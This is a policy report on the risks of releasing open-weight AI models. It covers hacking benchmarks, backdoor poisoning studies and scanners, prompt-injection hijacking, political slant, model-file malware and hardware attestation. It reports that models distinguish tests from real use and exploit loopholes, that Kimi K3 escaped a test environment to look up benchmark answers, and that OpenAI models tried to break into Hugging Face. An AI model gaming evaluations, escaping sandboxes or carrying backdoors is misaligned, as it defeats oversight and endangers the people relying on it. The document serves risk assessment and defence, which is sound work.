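Nobody can recall a chemistry textbook either, so irreversibility alone doesn't make a release harmful. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people can already do with other available tools. The idea came from an earlier policy brief, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University. The test has six steps, illustrated here with criminals who might use a model to attack hospitals:

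1. Specify the threat: who the attackers are, what they want, and which part of the work the model would do. Here, a small gang wants to break into hospitals that run outdated software.
2. Work out the existing risk. The gang can already buy attack tools or hire a hacker.
3. Examine the existing defences, such as software updates, backups and staff who watch the network.
4. Look for evidence of added harm, ideally by comparing similar people working with and without the model.
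5. Estimate how hard it would be to defend against the added harm.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

Suppose such gangs break into 20 hospitals a year now and would break into 26 with the model. The marginal risk is six hospitals a year. If faster software updates would cut the total to 22, the release adds two break-ins a year and the cost of the updates, which a government can weigh against the benefits.

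In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to estimate the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that earlier studies disagreed partly because they covered different steps of risk assessment and made different assumptions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

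The risk that an open model adds beyond existing tools changes as models improve. It is almost zero for a model that repeats a textbook but may be large for one that can do 20 hours of an expert's work. The baseline also moves, because every open release becomes one of the existing tools against which the next is judged. If each new model makes some attack 5 per cent more likely to succeed than the best earlier open model did, and every developer considers 5 per cent acceptable, the success rate doubles after about 15 releases without anyone approving a doubling. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

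Comparisons with closed models can also be misleading. Releasing an open model may give attackers new capabilities even if a more capable closed model already exists, because they may not have access to the closed one. The better the safeguards on closed models work, the more an equally capable open model adds to the risk.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune the model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

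Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who has technical skill, good training software and over a million dollars for GPU time, but who cannot train such a model from scratch. They took the attacker's role and used OpenAI's best training methods to make the model as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking.

One biology test used 52 laboratory procedures that scientists had carried out themselves and that were not available online. The scientists introduced errors, and the model had to work out what had gone wrong. The fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline on long written questions about biological threats but fell short of experts at debugging another set of procedures. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on a test of practical know-how but lower on the other three internal tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High". On four outside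 tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing.

Extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. After the researchers trained it on 264 security puzzles, it still scored below o3. No model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional-level ones. An attacker could make that many attempts privately on downloaded software, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

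OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High" in either area, and the company released it. The study probably overstates how much the model added to existing open models, because the researchers did not give those models the same malicious training. It may understate what an attacker could achieve, since they used fairly small datasets and simple tools. OpenAI also had a stake in the result, though it published the comparisons that showed its model ahead of open rivals. The test covers only the harm that OpenAI's own methods could produce in 2025, and later methods may make the same weights more dangerous.

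### Hacking ability in 2026

Open models became much better at hacking within a year. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before the planned release of its weights. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The first test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model is given a flaw and must turn it into a working attack, with credit for each stage. K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, which was the best open-weight model at hacking in June. At the last stage, the attacker can run any program on the target machine. K3 did not reach this stage on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading closed models reached it on an average of 20.

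The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the leading US models to step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

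K3 was therefore well behind the best closed models, but the institutes had switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the gap is weak evidence of what a criminal could have done with the public versions. The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones. It was built with an attack route and had no defenders, and K3 was not penalized for setting off alarms. The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 solved tasks from a set on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025, but the best closed models were more reliable in long attacks.

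K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed much of the gap with closed models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's October model matched Anthropic's closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security. According to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, K3.1 Pro completed one attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Neither completed the hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models had.

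K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. As in the earlier tests, nobody was defending the networks, so AISI cautions that the results don't necessarily show that either model could break into a well-defended one.

Closed models can already carry out these attacks, but that is now a weak argument that releasing weights adds little risk. Anthropic monitors requests to Mythos and blocks dangerous ones, and in June the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from the model. Some people who could not get this ability from Anthropic can download it from Moonshot. It is still unclear how many more break-ins will follow. To find out, researchers would need to count real attacks that used open weights, which is hard because nobody can monitor how people use the models.

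### Biological misuse

The public evidence on biology is older and less direct. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) still relies on OpenAI's tests from August 2025. It reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on questions about practical know-how and troubleshooting relevant to biological threats. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well, and the best models came within five points of human experts' estimated score.

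That leaves little room for improvement on this test, so it is no longer very useful for assessing newer models. In July 2025, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed model, as "High" in biology. Open models have since become far more capable in general, and some have probably reached the same level in biology unless their developers removed the relevant knowledge. This is an inference from general progress. AISI's comparison of open and closed models covered only hacking, and the institute warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from it.

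A high test score is also further from real harm in biology than in hacking. A model that completes an attack on a simulated network has done much of what a real attacker would do, but someone who gets answers about viruses from a model would still have to obtain material and do the laboratory work. Most of OpenAI's biology tests were harmless substitutes for steps that are difficult in practice. The case for caution therefore depends more on how bad a biological attack could be than on evidence that open models have made one likely.

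### Removing dangerous material before training

Fine-tuning can undo refusals because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that had never learned the material would be harder to misuse. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and compared unfiltered training data with filtered versions.

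The filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. The strictest version deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.4 per cent of the main training set and 9.4 per cent of a smaller set used at the end. A less strict version used a small language model to check the flagged documents in the smaller set and kept those the model classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

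The researchers tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions about harmless facts related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent on the original test, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also scored each answer separately so that the model could not compare them. On this second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects.

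The filtered models also resisted tampering. The researchers fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text for up to 10,000 steps, and their knowledge of the dangerous material stayed low. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not bring the knowledge back either, which helps users adapt a model without accidentally removing its protection.

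The attack's ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour. The attacker OpenAI imagined could spend at least ten thousand times as much. Filtering clearly raised the cost of misuse, but the experiment doesn't show how much a well-funded attacker would have to pay.

Filtering didn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gave it in a document. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles the model's internal processing of chosen topics, did prevent this. The two worked better together than alone, but no combination withstood further training and supplied documents at the same time. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such documents could read them without the model's help. But a powerful model could explain the documents to someone who otherwise wouldn't understand them. The researchers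 also tried teaching models false biology, but this often increased the models' scores on the dangerous questions.

OpenAI used a milder approach for gpt-oss, cutting several biology datasets by about half. The model still did as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. A large model may be able to learn the material from the half that remains.

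Moonshot tried filtering in a much larger model. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company noticed that hacking ability kept rising during later training. It traced the rise to security material in its general data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. For the open release, it removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks.

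Moonshot then tested two versions on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. Each version received the program's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The version trained without the removal solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 per cent. The original K3 had solved 33.3 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

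The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the released model kept about 83 per cent of the improvement over K3. Judging by the published scores, it lost little of its usefulness for programming. It scored 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 per cent. This filtered version later matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

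Filtering worked better in *Deep Ignorance* for two likely reasons. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training, while Moonshot started from K3, which already had some hacking ability. Hacking also depends heavily on skills that every good programmer needs, such as reading unfamiliar code and finding mistakes. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses without harming a model's knowledge of law or history, but removing everything that helps with hacking would ruin the model for programming. Filtering should therefore work best on specialised knowledge with few ordinary uses.

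Moonshot's restraint also did little to limit attackers, who could download DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash instead. That model scored higher in the same test, at 85.7 per cent.

### Whether defenders gain as quickly as attackers

Open weights also help people who protect computer systems. AISI says that some of its safety research requires access to weights. O'Brien and colleagues released their models so that others could examine what filtering had changed. A bank can use a downloaded model to look for flaws in its confidential software. Moonshot argues that open access is especially helpful for checking old programs that are rarely reviewed for security.

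Closed models can be less useful in an emergency. Observatorio Global's *China's Kimi K3 fuels fears safety curbs are holding back US AI* reports complaints from technology platforms that closed US models refused to analyse certain cyberattacks. Defenders and attackers may both ask how the same malicious program works, so a model can't always tell them apart. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that OpenAI models tried to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, and that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend them off.

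Kapoor and colleagues also list a wider distribution of decision-making power as a benefit of openness. If only a few companies have the strongest models, they and their governments decide which hospitals and banks can use them to protect themselves. Shen (2026) reports in *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* that Anthropic initially limited Mythos to a select group of American organisations. Organisations elsewhere had to rely on others to find and repair the flaws that affected them.

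Attackers can benefit from a publicly released model sooner than defenders can. An attacker needs only one working attack, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything, and install it on every affected machine. AI can speed up the first three tasks, but installation is often delayed because staff and money are short or because the equipment, such as a hospital's, can't be switched off.

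Suppose a hospital takes 30 days to install a security patch after the software's maker publishes it. The patch reveals where the flaw is. If attackers need 20 days to turn this information into a working attack, the hospital is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts their time to one day, the hospital is exposed for 29 days. It would have to install patches within 11 days to keep its exposure at 10. Moonshot's test measured a closely related skill, since it used recently disclosed flaws.

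Defenders can do better with flaws that nobody has disclosed. By searching their own code first, they can repair a flaw before an attacker knows about it, and one repair by a large software maker eventually protects millions of users. They also know their own systems and can run a cheap model against them every night. At the prices AISI used in July, a long attempt on The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed Claude models. Over several years, cheap searches for flaws could make well-maintained software much safer. In the first months after a model's release, however, attackers probably gain more, especially against organisations that update slowly.

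Defenders have fewer quick fixes in biology than in software, because developing, testing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than patching code. Open models may help vaccine researchers a great deal, but this doesn't cancel the risk if the help arrives after an outbreak. A cautious government could therefore reasonably accept the open release of a model with strong hacking capabilities but oppose the release of one with similar capabilities in biology.

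### Staged release, testing and delay

Developers can reduce these risks without keeping every model closed. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler et al., 2023) discusses other ways to pursue the aims of open source. The current options are mostly meant to find dangers before publication or give defenders time to prepare, and each requires other people to use that time well.

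In a staged release, a developer first gives access to a few trusted organisations, then offers the model through an API, and publishes the weights last. During the early stages, the developer can see how people try to misuse the model and can still change or withdraw it. This works only if the stages last long enough for outsiders to test the model and somebody is willing to stop the release when the results are bad.

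Moonshot has recently planned only short gaps between announcing a model and releasing its weights. It announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their preliminary results on 23 July. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot set a deadline for the weights 12 days after the announcement. AISI published its comparison of that model with Mythos 5 on 8 December, more than a month after the weights had become public. Defenders could still use the findings as a warning, but it was too late for them to affect the release.

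Testing before release works only if testers make the model as dangerous as a capable attacker could. OpenAI's study did this, but few small developers can afford a seven-figure attack on their own model. Developers also need to set a limit in advance, because otherwise they can always find a reason to accept a worrying score. Models' behavior also makes testing harder. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes. In August, K3 escaped from a test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online.

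The framework proposes triggers for new evaluations, because fine-tuning and better tools can change a model's risk after release. Nobody can withdraw the weights by then, but the evaluations still help defenders decide what to repair. The framework also recommends the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the closed frontier. That would be a poor rule on its own, because a model slightly behind a very dangerous frontier could receive too little scrutiny.

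Moonshot relies partly on delay to limit misuse. It says that it doesn't want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. AISI found that K3.1 Pro matched a June model, which suggests that the safety margin isn't large, though newer closed models did better. The rule also sets no upper limit on ability, so if closed models improve faster, an open model can become much more dangerous while staying three months behind. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

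A delay therefore protects people only if defenders can make enough repairs before it ends and other developers also wait. Delay favours defenders who can use the closed models in the meantime. A hospital without that access may be unable to test its systems with such a model until attackers can download it too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that combining safeguards could substantially improve safety, but that it is unclear how well they will ultimately work.

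## Trusting foreign models and foreign data centres

A hospital that uses a downloaded model to find flaws in its systems also has to trust the model. The model may have a hidden behaviour, or it may give politically slanted answers and write insecure code. Someone may have tampered with the file before the hospital downloaded it. If the hospital rents a machine abroad instead, the host or its government may be able to read patients' records. The evidence is much stronger for some of these dangers than for others.

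### Hidden triggers in the weights

A model's developer could plant a backdoor, which stays dormant until its trigger appears. An outsider could also plant one, because developers train models on text from the public web, where anyone can post documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many documents an outsider would need to poison a model in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. A hundred documents didn't work, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage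 of the text, which would get harder as training sets grow.

Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the trigger would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the training text for models of up to 4 billion weights, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the figure was 10.5 per cent. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests didn't reveal the poisoning.

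That attack took about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the agent issued the command on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, in a single training run. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to a simple behaviour in a raw model, and is not an estimate of how many a working attack on a hospital would need. However, success with the file path rose steeply with model size, from 13 per cent in the smallest model to 52 and then 93 per cent. The largest models that countries download have hundreds of times more weights than any in this experiment.

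The researchers planted all these triggers themselves. Their results show that such attacks are possible, but they are not evidence that any developer has hidden a trigger in a released model.

An importer can't easily rule it out either. A tester who only asks questions has to stumble on the trigger, and *AI Integrity* (2026) judges such tests unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors. Access to the weights helps. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that prompts a model to repeat fragments of its training data, because models with backdoors tend to leak the poisoned examples. The scanner then checks whether any recurring phrase captures the model's attention and makes its output unusually predictable. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it caught 36 of 41 models poisoned to give a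 fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 per cent. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, a two-hundredth of Kimi K3's total. The scanner also works less well when the trigger leads to varied behaviour, such as writing subtly insecure code.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) presents a method for finding triggers without knowing what kind to look for. It trains a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the method ranked sensitive political topics far higher than chance would. But it can only flag a trigger if the test prompts include something similar, so a clean result doesn't prove that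 a model is safe.

### Slanted answers

Political slant is much easier to measure. In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The security news site iHLS reports that this part of the evaluation used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics.

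Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* found that Chinese models refused political questions far more often than non-Chinese models and gave shorter and less accurate answers. The refusal rates were 30 to 60 per cent for Chinese models and 0 to 3 per cent for Western ones, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The gap shrank on less sensitive questions, so differences in technology or markets can't fully explain it.

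Testing a model in only one language can miss most of its political slant. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the answer in Chinese. A Kenyan ministry would therefore learn little about a model's political slant in Swahili from an American test in English.

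The slant extends beyond Chinese history. The think tank CEPA describes an Estonian report in which DeepSeek was asked about atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha and gave a vague answer, adding that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue."

The refusals are good evidence that developers intended at least to obey the law. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and developers must register generative AI services with the internet regulator before a public launch. They had registered 611 by November 2025. The milder slant in Chinese is weaker evidence of intent. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI models can’t hallucinate away Chinese censorship*, reports that the American models GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. State media supply part of the Chinese text that every developer trains on, so a model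 can pick up some of this slant without its developer intending it.

### Insecure code and hijacked agents

The security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek's R1 model 50 programming tasks for *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). It added irrelevant descriptions of the customer, such as "based in Tibet", in 121 combinations, and repeated each prompt five times. Another AI model judged whether the code was secure. On a sample of 85 answers, it agreed with a human about vulnerable code 91 per cent of the time.

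DeepSeek's R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of cases when the prompt had no added description, and in 27.2 per cent when it said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Each figure comes from only 250 answers, so the difference is about 20 answers. CrowdStrike tested 121 variations of the prompt, and chance alone would probably produce a few gaps of that size. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single figure, because CrowdStrike found significantly worse code for several groups that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, including Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement.

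CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to sabotage code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate these groups with something bad, and that this association then affected unrelated work. The insecure code is therefore evidence of an unintended weakness. R1's refusals look more deliberate, since it refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

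Avoiding Chinese developers doesn't fully solve the problem. CrowdStrike also tested a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and it often showed even stronger biases. Many American open models are adaptations of Chinese ones.

CAISI's 2025 evaluation found another weakness, which matters most for agents that read email or browse the web. An attacker can hide instructions in a message to make the agent obey them instead of its user. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on leading American models. In the simulation, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. R1-0528 also answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

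These results don't suggest that DeepSeek wanted its users to be hacked, and Chinese developers can fix the problem. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the Chinese model. When CAISI's software searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 was hijacked sooner than closed American models. However, the American models ran with their providers' external safeguards, while GLM-5.2 ran with no added safeguards, so the test compares the products that customers get more than the models themselves.

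### Tampered files in public repositories

A model file can also carry ordinary malware. Microsoft explains that an attacker can insert malicious code that runs as soon as somebody loads the model. This is possible because many older model files use Python's "pickle" format, which can contain instructions as well as numbers.

In 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, including one that gave an outsider control of the user's machine. Some of the uploaders may have been researchers testing the site's defences, but the files could still run code. By April 2025, Protect AI, a company that scans the site, had flagged unsafe or suspicious features in about 51,700 models. Suspicious features are often harmless, so that number mostly measures how common risky formats are.

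Users can avoid most of this danger by choosing files in the safetensors format, which stores only numbers and a description of their layout. They can also compare the file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, with the one the developer published. If even one weight has changed, the two hashes won't match.

Malware scanners and safe file formats do not protect a user who trusts the wrong publisher. In 2023 the French start-up Mithril Security edited an open model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, then uploaded it under a name one letter away from that of the real developer, EleutherAI. The model otherwise behaved almost normally. The same trick would work with a false drug dose.

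### Data on someone else's machines

DeepSeek's app stores users' data in China, according to its privacy policy. Chinese law obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so the government could demand prompts and uploaded files. American providers carry a similar risk, because under the US CLOUD Act of 2018 American courts can order a company to hand over data that it controls, even if the data centre is abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement, though he said it had not happened.

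These laws show what governments may demand, but not how often they do so. The evidence of carelessness is firmer. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a DeepSeek database containing chat histories and secret keys. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs* also lists flaws that another company found in DeepSeek's iPhone app. South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to another Chinese company without the users' consent. DeepSeek made the transfer deliberately, but this isn't evidence that the Chinese state read the prompts.

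### What changes when the weights run at home

A country that moves a model onto its own machines solves most of the data problem, but the other dangers come with the file.

| Danger | On local machines | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger | Remains | Scan the weights; require approval for risky commands |
| Slanted answers | Trained slant remains; the provider's filters disappear | Test in local languages; fine-tune |
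| Insecure code and hijacking | Remains | Review code; limit what agents can reach |
| Tampered file | Remains until someone checks the file | Use a safe format; compare hashes |
| Data exposure | Mostly disappears | Block the machine's outgoing connections |

*InfoOps Bench* (2026) reports that Moonshot's API blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China before Kimi K3 could answer them. A local copy of the model has no such filter. But CrowdStrike still found refusals when it tested the raw weights of DeepSeek's R1, so those refusals must have come from training.

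Hosting can change a model's answers in other ways. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed clearly from those of the mostly Western models in the comparison, but the answers from the copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. A host can add instructions, filter answers or run a modified version, and the user sees only the model's name. A government should therefore test the exact copy it plans to use.

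Running an agent on local machines also doesn't make it harmless. If an agent with a hidden trigger can reach the internet, it can send files abroad from a computer inside the ministry.

### Checking a rented machine

Few countries can run everything at home, and a user who rents a machine abroad needs some way to check what it does. Many recent processors, and Nvidia's data-centre GPUs since the H100, offer remote attestation, a proof signed by the hardware that a particular program is running:

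1. The chip's maker puts a secret key inside each chip and publishes the information needed to check its signatures.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the software it loads.
3. The user sends a random number. The chip signs that number together with the hash and returns both, so the host can't reuse an old answer.
4. The user checks the signature and compares the hash with that of software somebody has already inspected. If they match, the user sends the data, encrypted so that only the protected part of the machine can read it.

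The chip keeps the data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only for processing, so an administrator who copies the memory gets scrambled numbers. This protects the researcher in Nairobi much better than a promise in a contract would.

The signature proves which software started, but not that the software is safe. If the weights contain a backdoor, the chip will still certify the model. The hash may not cover the weights unless the inspected program checks them when it loads them. The user also has to trust the chip's maker, which for most advanced chips is an American company subject to American law. A valid signature does not show which country the machine is in, which the proposed US location checks are meant to establish.

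The host also has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, American researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to steal keys and forge these proofs on Intel and AMD systems. Both companies consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their protections. Attestation therefore protects well against a curious employee or a remote hacker, but poorly against a government that can send engineers to the data centre. It also can't stop the host from switching the machine off.

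Homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust the chip, because the machine calculates on encrypted numbers and never has the key. For large language models, it is still typically thousands of times slower than computing on unencrypted data. At a thousandfold slowdown, an hour's work on a machine that costs $24 an hour would cost $24,000. For now, the most sensitive data should stay on domestic machines, even if that means using a smaller model.

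### Bans and who does the testing

In 2025 several governments restricted DeepSeek, mostly its app and online service.

| Government | Measure in 2025 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | Inadequate answers about privacy |
| Taiwan | Banned it in public bodies | Data leaving for China |
| Australia | Banned its products on government systems | Security risk |
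| South Korea | Suspended new downloads of the app for about two months | Breaches of privacy law |
| Czechia | Banned its products in public administration | Chinese state access to data |

Several American states and federal agencies also banned DeepSeek's app from official devices. These measures respond to data exposure, and most still let private citizens and companies download the weights. The Czech cyber agency exempted open models that run locally and have no contact with DeepSeek's servers. That exemption is sensible if the concern is data exposure. A ban on the app does not address slant or hidden triggers in the model itself, which a ministry can import just as easily by using the same model through an American cloud company.

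Critics of the bans can reply that much of the evidence comes from a rival. CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and its job under America's AI plan includes looking for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. When CAISI published the DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". That conclusion helps a government that wants to export its own models. Some choices in the evaluation also favour the American side. For example, the finding that DeepSeek costs more rests on a comparison with one American model, which was 35 per cent cheaper for similar performance.

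The conflict of interest is a reason to check the results, and open weights make that possible. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran downloaded copies of Z.ai's and DeepSeek's weights on its own cloud servers instead of using the companies' services, so anyone with enough accelerators can test the same files. Several other studies support the findings on censorship. The findings on hijacking are harder to confirm because CAISI keeps its test private to stop developers from training on it. CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers, including GLM-5.2's resistance to known attacks. It would have little reason to do so if it only wanted to discredit them.

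### Sharing tests and warnings

Most governments can't afford a testing institute of their own, so they would gain a lot from accepting each other's results. Under the Common Criteria arrangement, about 30 countries already recognise each other's security certificates for IT products. The arrangement covers only fairly basic levels of testing, and even countries that trust each other still keep the most demanding checks for themselves. China isn't a member.

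AI models are harder to certify because small differences in set-up change test results. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. CAISI also ran a compressed version of the weights, and checked for errors by reproducing two of the developer's published scores. A useful certificate would need to state the hash of the model file, the settings, the languages and the safeguards, and it would expire when anyone fine-tuned the model.

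British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together, and an international network of public testing bodies, including Kenya's, has published a list of key practices for measuring AI systems, according to NIST, the American standards agency. Sharing methods is still some way from promising to accept another country's test results. Such a promise is realistic for tests that others can repeat, such as tests of resistance to known hijacking attacks, but it would be unwise for hidden triggers, because no existing test can show that a model has none.

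Rival countries may do better to start by testing the same model file separately and publishing both results. If Chinese and American institutes agreed that a model was easy to hijack, a third country could accept the finding without trusting either government.

China and the United States have so far taken more modest steps. During President Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026, they set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "SI", for super intelligence. Neither announcement defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and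 Murphy (2026) note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

The channel could still be valuable in a crisis. If an AI agent attacked a power grid from servers in the other country, a quick call could help the victim's government tell an accident from an act of war. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) report that experts see room for cooperation on cyber security and crisis management, where both countries are vulnerable, but that mistrust remains an obstacle. The channel would also be useful only if both sides answered calls, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

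Countries that import models have no direct access to this channel. If DeepSeek or OpenAI discovered a backdoor in a model that hospitals in Nairobi were using, the US and Chinese governments could warn each other without telling Kenya. A duty on developers to notify every known user would protect importers better, although the developer of a downloadable model doesn't know who most of its users are.

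## How chip export controls affect shared computing

The operator of a shared data centre must check whether US law allows a foreign user to have access before letting them log in. This applies even to a centre outside the United States with no American owner, because US export controls can apply to a chip wherever it goes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses such exports, considers how powerful a chip is, where it is going, who will use it and what for.

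### How US law classifies a chip

The main measure of power is total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It works twice as fast with 8-bit values, so its TPP is the same, and a maker can't change the rating much by advertising a different number format.

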